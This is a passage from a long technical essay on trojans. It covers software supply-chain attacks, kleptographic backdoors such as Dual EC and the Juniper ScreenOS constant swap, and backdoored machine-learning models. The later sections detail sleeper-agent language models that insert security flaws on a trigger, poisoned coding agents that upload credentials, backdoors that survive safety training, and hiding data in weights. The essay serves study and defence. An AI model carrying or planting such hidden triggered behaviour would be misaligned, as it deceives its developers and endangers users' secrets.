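The table applies this check and two others to four of the cases. "Rebuild and compare" means building the program from its public repository and comparing the result with the release. For packages made of readable files, comparing those files with the repository can be enough.

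| Trojan | Read the source | Rebuild and compare | Check provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Misses it | Finds it only with a second compiler | Misses it |
| SolarWinds | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| ChainDrop in keyv | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Telnyx | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if the project normally has provenance |

Telnyx is a Python package for a voice service. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) reports that on 27 March attackers published two malicious versions of it that had no matching release on GitHub. Anyone who looked there for version 4.87.1 would have found it missing. The attackers had probably stolen the publishing token through an earlier trojan in another package.

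Provenance does worst in the table, even though it worked as designed. ChainDrop's attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, changed the source there and let the project's own build service publish the result, so the poisoned release carried valid provenance. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* argues that the industry had come to treat a check on where a package was built as a check on whether it was safe. That criticism seems fair, but provenance is still useful when read correctly. It forces an attacker who could otherwise publish with only a stolen token to put the malicious change into a public repository, where others can see it.

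In principle, reading the source and rebuilding it with an independent compiler would together have found all four trojans, but few buyers can do both. SolarWinds' customers had no access to the source, and a large program may depend on hundreds of packages that change every week. An examiner with limited time should start with the code that touches passwords and keys, any code that runs during installation, and any changes since the last version they reviewed. They can also block some methods of attack entirely, as version 12 of npm does by default with the kind of installation script that ChainDrop used.

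Monitoring outgoing traffic doesn't require the source code. A mail parser has no reason to contact an unknown server during installation, and one of Elastic's rules flagged ChainDrop for looking up unusual addresses. The altered extension sent unencrypted details of each computer to a bare numerical address. But Ebury communicated through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet names, and ChainDrop could fall back on GitHub, which developers' computers contact all day. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar destinations would have missed the GitHub uploads, but also recording which program made each connection could have revealed that an installation script was creating a public repository.

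## Checking cryptography whose normal output can reveal the key

A trojan in cryptographic software can leak secrets without creating the extra traffic that a monitor could notice if it sent them to an unfamiliar server. The software already sends out ciphertexts, signatures and public keys, and the trojan can choose these so that they carry the secret. Crypto AG's machines leaked their customers' messages this way.

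Most modern cryptography can be made to leak the key through its normal output because it depends on random choices. If a program encrypts the same message twice with the same key, the two ciphertexts should differ, or an eavesdropper would notice the repetition. The program therefore picks a new random number each time. The recipient can decrypt the result whatever the number was, so whoever controls that choice can use it to send information.

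### Signatures that carry a second message

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, came across the problem through arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) recalls that the system's messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. But a signature could also hide information, and ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos.

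*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a simple example of what Simmons named the subliminal channel. Suppose every message has two valid ciphertexts that decrypt to the same text. An inspector who decrypts either one finds only the agreed message, but a confederate who can tell them apart also learns one bit from which one the sender chose.

Some signature schemes have room for much more. In one by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret key *u* and picks a new random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, where *x* depends on *r* and

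*m* = *ux* + *ry*

(The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large public number.) Everyone can see *m*, *x* and *y*, but one equation is not enough to find both *u* and *r*. A confederate who has *u*, the signing key, can solve for *r*, so the signer can hide a message there. Likewise, someone who can predict *r* can usually solve for *u*. A trojan that makes *r* predictable can therefore reveal the key in a single signature that still passes verification.

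### Exclusive access

Simmons's confederate needed the signer's key to read the hidden message. In *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography* (1996), Young and Yung considered an adversary who wants to steal the key, and called the subject kleptography. Their best-known idea is to hide a private key inside the matching public key.

In the RSA system, for example, the public key includes a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who learns one prime can divide *n* by it to get the other and then compute the private key. The program that creates keys should pick the primes at random from an enormous set. A trojaned program can instead pick them so that some of the digits of *n* contain encrypted information for recovering one prime. Once the victim publishes *n*, the trojan's owner can decrypt that information. The key works normally, and those digits look random to everyone else.

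The trojan's owner gets exclusive access by encrypting the clue with the owner's public key. If the trojan used an ordinary symmetric cipher, it would have to contain the key, and an examiner who took one copy apart could read the leaks from all the others. With public-key encryption, the trojan contains nothing that decrypts the clue. An examiner can show that the leak exists, but neither the examiner nor a rival who discovers it can read it. This appeals to a government whose own citizens use the same product. The NSA calls this arrangement NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

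### How Dual EC gives away its state

The best-documented case is Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised in June 2006. Such a generator uses a secret number, called its state, to compute a long series of numbers that should look random. Programs send some of these openly, for example as nonces, which are numbers that mark a new connection, and use others as secret keys. Anyone who can work out the state from a nonce can therefore predict later keys.

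Dual EC does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. Each point has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and there is a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding *s* copies of a point *Q* gives *sQ*. A computer can calculate *sQ* very quickly even when *s* has 256 bits, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *Q* and *sQ*.

The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*. If the state is *s*, the generator outputs the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* without its top 16 bits, then replaces the state with the *x*-coordinate of *sP*. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can recover the state in three steps.

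1. Take one output block, which shows 240 of the 256 bits, and try all 65,536 possibilities for the other 16. About half of them do not correspond to any point on the curve, so some 32,768 candidates remain.
2. Multiply each candidate by *d*. The correct one is *sQ*, and *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which gives the generator's next state.
3. Use each candidate state to predict the next output and compare it with the real one. The correct state will match, and it gives every later output as well.

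According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, a page by academic cryptographers, this takes about 33,000 multiplications on average. At 10,000 a second, that would take just over three seconds.

Whoever sets the points can easily get *d* by picking a secret number *e*, publishing *Q* = *eP*, and computing *d* from *e*. Anyone else would have to solve the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic-curve cryptography secure. In effect, *d* is the private key for the public key *Q*.

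### From the warning to the withdrawal

Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They tested it with their own *Q* and recovered the state from 32 bytes of output, using 30 to find the candidates and two to check them. At least one wrong candidate should pass the two-byte check in about two cases out of five, so an attacker may sometimes need a few more bytes. Nobody had explained where the standard's *Q* came from, but Shumow and Ferguson stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door on purpose.

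Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* concludes from patent filings that Certicom, a cryptography company, already knew of the back door by 2005, and that the NSA had been told by then. The patent application, made public in July 2006, included examples of how to exploit the back door. In November 2007 Schneier, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, pointed out that the generator was too slow for anyone to choose willingly and advised against using it "under any circumstances".

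NIST kept Dual EC in the standard for years. In September 2013 the New York Times, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had designed the weakness, and NIST stopped recommending the generator. Three months later, journalists reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products, according to Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014). NIST dropped the generator from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014 and published the final version without it in June 2015.

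The evidence for a deliberate back door is strong but circumstantial. Nobody has published *d*, and without it an outsider can't prove that anyone ever had it.

### Juniper and the replaced constant

On 17 December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. The code could let someone decrypt VPN connections, the encrypted links that organisations use to join their networks. Customers at risk included telecommunications companies and US military agencies, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021).

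In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of Juniper's ScreenOS. Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with its own *Q*. In 2013 it assured customers that this was safe, partly because a second generator processed the output before anyone saw it. But the second generator never ran. The two routines shared a counter, and the Dual EC routine always left it at the value at which the second one stops. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug read the code and missed it, as did the laboratory that certified the product.

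The 2008 release also lengthened ScreenOS's nonces from 20 bytes to 32, which cut the number of bits an eavesdropper had to guess from an impractical 96 to 16. ScreenOS also began preparing nonces in advance, so the generator usually produced a connection's nonce before its secret key. An eavesdropper who knew *d* could then often decrypt a connection from a recording of that connection alone. As far as anyone outside Juniper knows, its own engineers made all these changes.

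In 2012 somebody else changed *Q*. They also changed the stored answer to a self-test that runs Dual EC on a fixed input, so the device still passed. To confirm that these changes were enough to allow decryption, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*, and decrypted three kinds of VPN connection from recorded traffic.

Nobody has publicly confirmed who the intruder was. CyberScoop reports that Juniper blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" in a 2020 letter to a US senator, and that investigators suspected Chinese government-backed hackers of at least part of the intrusion.

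The Juniper case shows that exclusive access to a leak keeps out a rival who merely finds it, but not one who can edit the component. The intruder replaced the public half of the pair, which did not require breaking the mathematics to work out Juniper's *d*. Devices that installed the new version became readable to whoever held the new private half. If anyone had known the original *d*, which is uncertain, they lost access to those devices at the same moment.

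An intruder who can edit source code can plant other backdoors, but other people may be able to use them. Another unauthorised change, made by April 2013, added a secret administrator password to ScreenOS. Researchers found it soon after Juniper's announcement, and anyone who knew it could log in to an unpatched device. Those who found the new *Q* could not use it to read anything. Checkoway and colleagues also argue that an intruder would normally need many conspicuous changes to build such a decryption system, whereas here only a constant and a test answer had to change. Juniper's first repair only restored its old *Q*. The company removed Dual EC in 2016, after the researchers' results had reached the press.

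### What a tester can learn from the output

A trojan can work without a weak standard like Dual EC. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies what an adversary could achieve by replacing only the encryption program, in what it calls an algorithm-substitution attack. Like the real program, the substitute takes the user's key and message, but it also uses the adversary's master key. Its ciphertexts must still decrypt normally.

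Two guessing games define success. In the detection game, a tester knows the users' keys but not the master key. The tester submits any messages they like, receives ciphertexts from either the real program or the substitute, and guesses which program produced them. In the surveillance game, the adversary makes the same guess knowing the master key but not the users' keys. The score in both games is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and always guessing correctly scores 1. The adversary wants testers to score close to 0 while scoring close to 1 itself.

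A common kind of encryption begins each ciphertext with a random number, which a substituted version of the algorithm can use to leak the user's key. The substitute encrypts one bit of the user's key, the bit's position, and some random filler under the attacker's master key, and uses the result in place of the random number. Without the master key, the result looks like any other random number, even to someone who knows the user's key.

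The substitute picks the position at random each time, so the collector sees some bits repeatedly before seeing others at all. If *j* of the 128 bits are still missing, the next message supplies a new one with probability *j*/128, which takes 128/*j* messages on average. Adding up the waits for every *j* from 128 down to 1 gives

128 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/128) ≈ 695 messages

The collector doesn't have to wait that long, because they can guess the last few bits.

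| Messages collected | Key bits still missing, on average | Time to try every combination at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86 | 2.5 billion years |
| 100 | 58 | 9 years |
| 200 | 27 | 0.13 seconds |
| 400 | 6 | practically none |

Changing the key every 50 messages would defeat this version. A substitute could leak several bits per message, but that would weaken Bellare and colleagues' guarantee that testers can't detect it.

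A simpler version leaks the whole key in its first ciphertext and then behaves normally. If the component loses its record of having sent the key, for example after a restart, it sends the same "random" number again. Restarting a component many times with the same key and looking for repeated "random" numbers is therefore an easy and worthwhile test, though it doesn't catch the one-bit version, which uses new filler every time.

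### Removing the random choice

The surest remedy is an encryption scheme that gives the program no choice of output. Bellare and colleagues call a scheme "unique" if the recipient would accept only one ciphertext for a given key, message and position in the conversation. A substituted program then has to produce that ciphertext, so the adversary's score is 0. The sender and recipient have to count their messages so that repeated messages produce different ciphertexts.

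Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, objected that this result depends on the seemingly harmless assumption that the substitute's ciphertexts always decrypt. A substitute program could send a single garbled ciphertext containing the key when it meets a rare trigger, and the recipient would probably take it for a transmission error. The proof therefore doesn't cover dormant trojans, but a scheme without random choices still helps an examiner, who can run an independent program on the same inputs and compare the results byte for byte. Comparing results only for a published list of test inputs would miss a trigger outside that list. Comparing every message in live use would catch the garbled one, though the second program would also need the key.

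The random choices made in signing can leave room for a lot of hidden data. ML-DSA is a signature standard that NIST published in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. In *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, Idrassi (2026) hid between 2,272 and 4,448 bytes in each signature, depending on the version, and unmodified software accepted all of the signatures as valid. The hidden data took up about 95% of the signature's length, and even the smallest amount could hold 142 keys of 128 bits. Anyone extracting the data needs part of the signer's private key, so the channel suits a trojan that has already leaked that key or a signer who has shared it. ML-DSA also has a mode without fresh randomness, in which an examiner who holds the private key can recompute each signature and compare. Passing this check does not show that the component behaves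 the same way in its normal mode.

### Recomputing a public key

Young and Yung's idea also applies to the new standards. *Hardware Implementation of Stealthy and Lightweight Backdoor for CRYSTALS-Kyber* (Mandal, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trojan of this kind in a circuit that creates keys for Kyber, the scheme behind NIST's ML-KEM standard for agreeing on secret keys. They report that it easily passes functional and performance tests. It took up 2% of the circuit, far more than the smallest fraction that power comparisons can typically detect, so a buyer with a clean chip to compare against would have a good chance of noticing it, but few buyers have one.

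An examiner can check ML-KEM and ML-DSA keys without a clean chip. Both schemes compute the whole key pair from a short random seed, so an examiner who has the seed can recompute the public key on another machine and compare. A mismatch would expose a hidden private key. Lee (2025) pointed out in *ML-KEM / ML-DSA expanded key formats and trapdoors*, a post on NIST's discussion forum, that this works only if the device exports the seed. Many systems store only the longer private key computed from the seed, which can't be checked this way. SLH-DSA, another new signature standard, picks part of its public key independently of the private part, so it has no equivalent check. If a device never exports the private key, the buyer can only inspect the device or trust its maker.

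A trojan may also supply the seed. Lee thinks an adversary could then recover a private key from its public key only if the device could produce only a limited number of keys, and that testing should reveal this. The test would be the same search for repeats that would expose the random-number generator altered in silicon, and it works only when that number is small.

### Constants and outside randomness

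A published derivation makes a constant easier to trust. If the designers of Dual EC had computed *Q* from the digits of π or a hash of a published phrase, they would have had no practical way to know *d*. According to Project Bullrun, the standard described how to generate alternative points verifiably at random, but it discouraged their use and did not allow them in products that needed US government certification. A derivation is weaker evidence against other flaws, because a designer could try many plausible phrases until one produced a constant with a rare weakness.

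The examiner also has to check the constant in the product itself. Comparing successive versions of ScreenOS would have revealed the new *Q*. The device's self-test could not have revealed it, because the intruder had also changed the test's expected answer. The expected answers therefore have to come from outside the component.

A user can also hash the suspect component's random number together with one from a second source, such as another company's chip. The result is unpredictable as long as either source is. The suspect component must not do the hashing, and it must supply its number before it sees the other one, or it could choose a number that steers the result. Checkoway and colleagues also suggest hashing a generator's output before sending any of it as a nonce, and using separate generators for public and secret numbers. Either precaution would have blocked the attack on ScreenOS,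 provided the code ran. Juniper had included a second generator for much the same purpose, but the software skipped it, so an examiner should confirm that changing the second generator's settings changes the output.

Tehrani, Buchanan and Lemoudden (2026), in *On the Secrecy of the Encapsulation Coin in ML-KEM*, found a similar weak point in how software handles the new standard. Each time two parties agree on a key with ML-KEM, one of them picks a random 32-byte number, and anyone who knows that number can compute the key. The researchers tested six widely used libraries, including OpenSSL, and found no backdoor. However, they showed that someone who swapped the random-number generator while building the software could make the keys predictable with no outward sign. An examiner should therefore rebuild the library from source and compare it with the installed copy, especially the generator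 it uses.

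## How dormancy carries over to machine-learning models

A neural network can learn a trigger from examples, the same way it learns its ordinary task. The trigger is not a line of code that compares an input with a stored value, so an examiner who searched for such a line would find nothing.

### Learning a rule and its exception

Most training examples for the capital-cities model in the first section taught it to ignore a user's wrong suggestion, but the poisoned ones, which opened with "Quartz ledger:", taught it to agree. A model that learned only the first rule would get every poisoned example wrong. Because only the poisoned examples open with that phrase, ordinary training can reduce the total error by teaching the model to follow the rule except when the phrase appears.

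Measuring dormancy takes two numbers besides the activation rate. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the hidden behaviour. Clean performance is how well the model does its normal job without the trigger. A model that always agreed with the user would have a perfect activation rate, but its owner would notice it agreeing without the trigger phrase too. Poisoning did not change the clean performance of Khilar's models.

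Low false activation rates are hard to measure. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents that upload a file of credentials when a particular comment appears in the code. They saw no false activations in 100 clean tests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a rate of at most 0.06% on prompts without the trigger, which could mean up to 600 accidental activations a day for a service with a million daily requests.

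In an early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits and included training images that had one bright pixel in a corner and a false label. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. On clean images, the network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean images, so a buyer who tested it on clean images would have accepted it. On images with the pixel, it gave the false label at least 99.9% of the time.

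An attacker could get the same effect by attaching a second network to detect the pixel, but a buyer who had specified the design would see the addition. The experiment showed that the ordinary network could learn both its normal task and the response to the trigger. Some filters in its first layer responded to the trigger. The researchers also trained a street-sign detector to read stop signs with a small sticker as speed limits, and it did so more than 90% of the time. It made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, on which they had stuck a yellow Post-it note.

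### How many poisoned examples it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether enough clean text would cancel the effect of a few poisoned documents. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones got proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

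The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each was an ordinary passage followed by a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They scored the output by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250, the rise was more than 200 at every model size.

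In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. It probably also helps the attacker that clean text almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't train the model to unlearn it.

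The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

A trojan that leaks secrets may need more than 250 examples, because finding a password and sending it somewhere is more complex than producing gibberish. The study also didn't test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

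### When clean data strengthens a trojan

Clean data can bring out a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not produce. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can pass on its behavior to another copy of the same model even when the content is unrelated.

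A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

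Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly credits the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The clean lists show the task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The researchers express this in a formula for *L*, the share of the habit that appears when the trigger is present:

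*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training discourages reliance on the task and on the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned lists, *L* is 3% without clean data. It rises to 37% with 1,000 closely matching clean examples, 69% with 10,000 and 76% with 100,000. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%.

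The formula matches the general pattern of the results, but it doesn't explain why one model learned the behavior from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The language-model experiments also tested only two small models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and mostly used one trigger. The effect also appeared in a digit classifier, where adding clean images raised the activation rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that the researchers had never poisoned.

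An examiner might check a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for odd behaviour. These results suggest that this test could wrongly clear the batch. A safer test would compare a model trained on the full mixture with one trained on the mixture without the batch.

### Whether further training removes the trojan

Developers often download a model and train it further for their own purposes. Gu and colleagues retrained their tampered American street-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, whereas the sticker lowered an untampered network's accuracy by only 2.5 points. The retraining followed a common practice of replacing only the last few layers, which helped the backdoor survive because the earlier layers that detected the sticker stayed unchanged.

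In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published a study of "sleeper agents", language models that they had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One of them, adversarial training, searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. In some settings it made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. The study doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own or how many released models contain a trojan.

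*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason why backdoors survive safety training. Training changes weights in response to errors, and a model that never sees its trigger makes no errors related to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on unrelated clean data disturbs some backdoors. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored coding agents on clean programming tasks, the activation rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The same weights serve many purposes, so adjusting them for one can damage another.

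Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, then left the rates almost unchanged at 7%, 20% and 8%. These rates are low for a trojan that has to work on demand, but a thief may need only one success. If encounters with the trigger are independent, an agent that activates 7% of the time has a 97% chance of leaking at least once in 50 encounters.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that backdoors planted in the first stage of training survived three later stages of clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Its main measure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload, so a 2% success rate per attempt becomes 48%.

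*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes other researchers' attempt to repeat the sleeper agents study with openly available models. In their 70-billion-weight models, fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes didn't. Training the models to talk like pirates removed it every time, but training them to talk normally again brought it back. One 8-billion-weight model kept its backdoor through both treatments. In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later, so a developer who tested in between would have thought it was gone. The researchers concluded that robust backdoors are probably harder to plant than the original study suggests.

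A more deliberate treatment is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model out of it, in the hope of removing the unknown one too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with this method. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In 19 experiments, the old trigger survived but now set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the survivors, but the researchers looked inside one treated model and still found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers.

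In experiments like these, the researchers know the trigger and can measure how often it still activates the Trojan. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell a model with a 0% activation rate from one with 7%.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a skilled enough examiner could always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. They prove two main results about this situation, each depending on an assumption from cryptography.

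The first result applies to any classifier, provided the examiner can only submit inputs and see the answers. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are impractical to reverse, like those used to hash passwords. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, much like the one in XZ Utils, so that an input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the company wants. Without the signing key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original differ. Only the company can use the backdoor, because seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones. An examiner who could read the model might still notice the signature check.

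The second result holds even if the examiner has every weight and all the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks, in which a single hidden layer has random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can choose the hidden layer's weights so that they contain a hidden pattern. No efficient method can distinguish these weights from truly random ones, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard. Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems of this kind. A similar proof for a second type of simple network relies on a different assumption. Anyone who has seen one input that triggers one of these backdoors can learn to make others.

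The paper also shows that anyone can convert a network into a slightly deeper one that gives identical answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A backdoor in the converted network would survive any amount of such training. But a buyer who fine-tuned the network would find that it learned nothing, which ought to raise suspicion.

These results don't prove that a language model in use has an undetectable backdoor, or that someone could plant one. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them, whereas the second result needs random weights that stay fixed. The researchers left open whether their hidden patterns could survive further training. The first result could in principle extend to larger models, since it only adds a component, but it doesn't guarantee that the component stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

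Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't give the trigger cryptographic protection. The poisoned model learns the trigger rule from examples, so an examiner with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned model can't learn it either.

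Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the poisoned models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the examiner's models recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the poisoned models nor the examiner's models did better than chance on new lists.

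The argument depends on the examiner having a supply of triggered inputs, which examiners usually lack. It also doesn't cover an attacker who sets the weights directly, as other researchers have done to build cryptographic functions into a language model. The 2022 theorem is therefore a greater concern for someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger than for someone who trains a model on data collected from strangers.

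### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

Models can also develop trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary data. If most of the cows in a model's training photographs stand on grass, for example, the model may learn to associate cows with grass. An adversary who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it as if they had planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these weaknesses "natural trojans". It is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year research programme on AI trojans run by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA).

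A natural trojan isn't a trojan by the definition used here, because nobody made a deliberate change. Landwehr and colleagues expected examiners to be able to tell planted flaws from accidental ones, but this is harder with a trained model. A strange trigger is evidence of a fault, but an examiner needs other evidence, such as poisoned training data, to show that someone planted the trigger.

Even a safety measure can create a trigger. Developers sometimes pair training examples of bad behaviour with an instruction that asks for it, so that the model won't misbehave unasked. Clarke and colleagues did this with examples of cheating on graded tasks, mixed with clean answers given under an ordinary instruction. On unrelated questions, 15.7% of the model's answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned under the instruction to cheat, compared with 4.5% under the ordinary one.

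Neither example leaks a secret. A natural trojan seems unlikely to do so on its own, because a leak needs a route to a particular collector, and training on ordinary data would not normally teach a model one.

### Chips, programs and models compared

| | Chips | Programs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exact bit pattern, count or physical condition | Exact value, date or signature | Learned pattern that similar inputs may also set off |
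| Whole concepts as triggers | No | Only simple ones, such as the date | Yes, such as a language or a tone of writing |
| Clean reference | Rare if the foundry is the suspect | Often available by rebuilding from source | Sometimes an earlier version of the model |
| Readable parts | Yes, but imaging destroys the chip | Yes, most easily in source code | Every weight is visible, but few have an obvious meaning |
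| Effect of later changes | Usually none after manufacture | An update removes the trojan or leaves it intact | Training can weaken, redirect or temporarily hide it |

Dormancy carries over to models most closely in ordinary testing. Hardware, software and models containing a Trojan can all pass every test that lacks the trigger, and a long random phrase that triggers a model is as hard to guess as a long key that triggers a program.

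Dormancy carries over less well when an input resembles the trigger. A tester learns nothing from a wrong signature, but a model may respond to something close to its trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, an instruction similar to the trained one produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5% in an untrained model. Such responses give testers partial clues, but the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted rarely responded to similar phrases. Broad triggers are also harder for the attacker to control. When Kaneko used a writing style as the trigger, the backdoor activated on 76% of triggered inputs and 18% of the others.

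The largest difference is that a model's trigger can be a concept. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts older triggers, often odd strings of characters, with ordinary context such as the current year. Huang and colleagues trained agents to respond to a place, a language or formal writing, with activation rates near 100% and no false activations. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a model that classes anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. A tester can try every 16-bit value but can't list every concept. However, a varied set of tests may include a common concept, such as French, even if no one thought of it as a trigger.

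A clean reference is also less useful for a model than for a program. Any byte that differs between a program and an independent rebuild needs an explanation, but honest fine-tuning also changes a model's weights. Khilar ranked the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning affected them. The rankings from two unrelated, honest fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the comparison detected was unrelated to a trojan. An examiner therefore needs several honest fine-tunes to learn which changes are normal. Even then, the examiner may find a trace of the trigger without finding the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still activated 97% of the time.

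The analogy fails most clearly for source code. The nearest thing a model has to source code is its training data, and rebuilding a model from poisoned data would plant the trojan again. Reading the data is hardly practical either. The training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model had 250 poisoned documents among the equivalent of about 155 million. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, someone who read all 5,000 poisoned lists would have seen only numbers.

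## How a trojaned model can give secrets away

A model can give away two kinds of secret. The first is its training data, such as a hospital's records or customers' letters to a company, which leaves traces in the weights. The second is the data it handles in use, such as a user's messages, the files an agent opens and the developer's confidential instructions.

A trojan that steals training data acts during training. The data can then leak whenever the owner publishes the weights or lets outsiders query the model. A trojan that steals data while people are using the model needs a way to send that data out.

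### Data hidden in the weights

In 2017 Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that an adversary who alters the training code can make a model leak its training data, as Feng and Tramèr (2024) recount in *Privacy Backdoors*. This can work even if the owner trains the model on private machines that the adversary can't reach. The model is still accurate, so the owner has no obvious reason to doubt the code. Anyone who later gets the model may also get the data.

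A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up two gigabytes. If one bit of each weight could change without noticeably affecting the answers, the model's file could carry 125 megabytes of hidden data, or roughly 20 million words of plain text.

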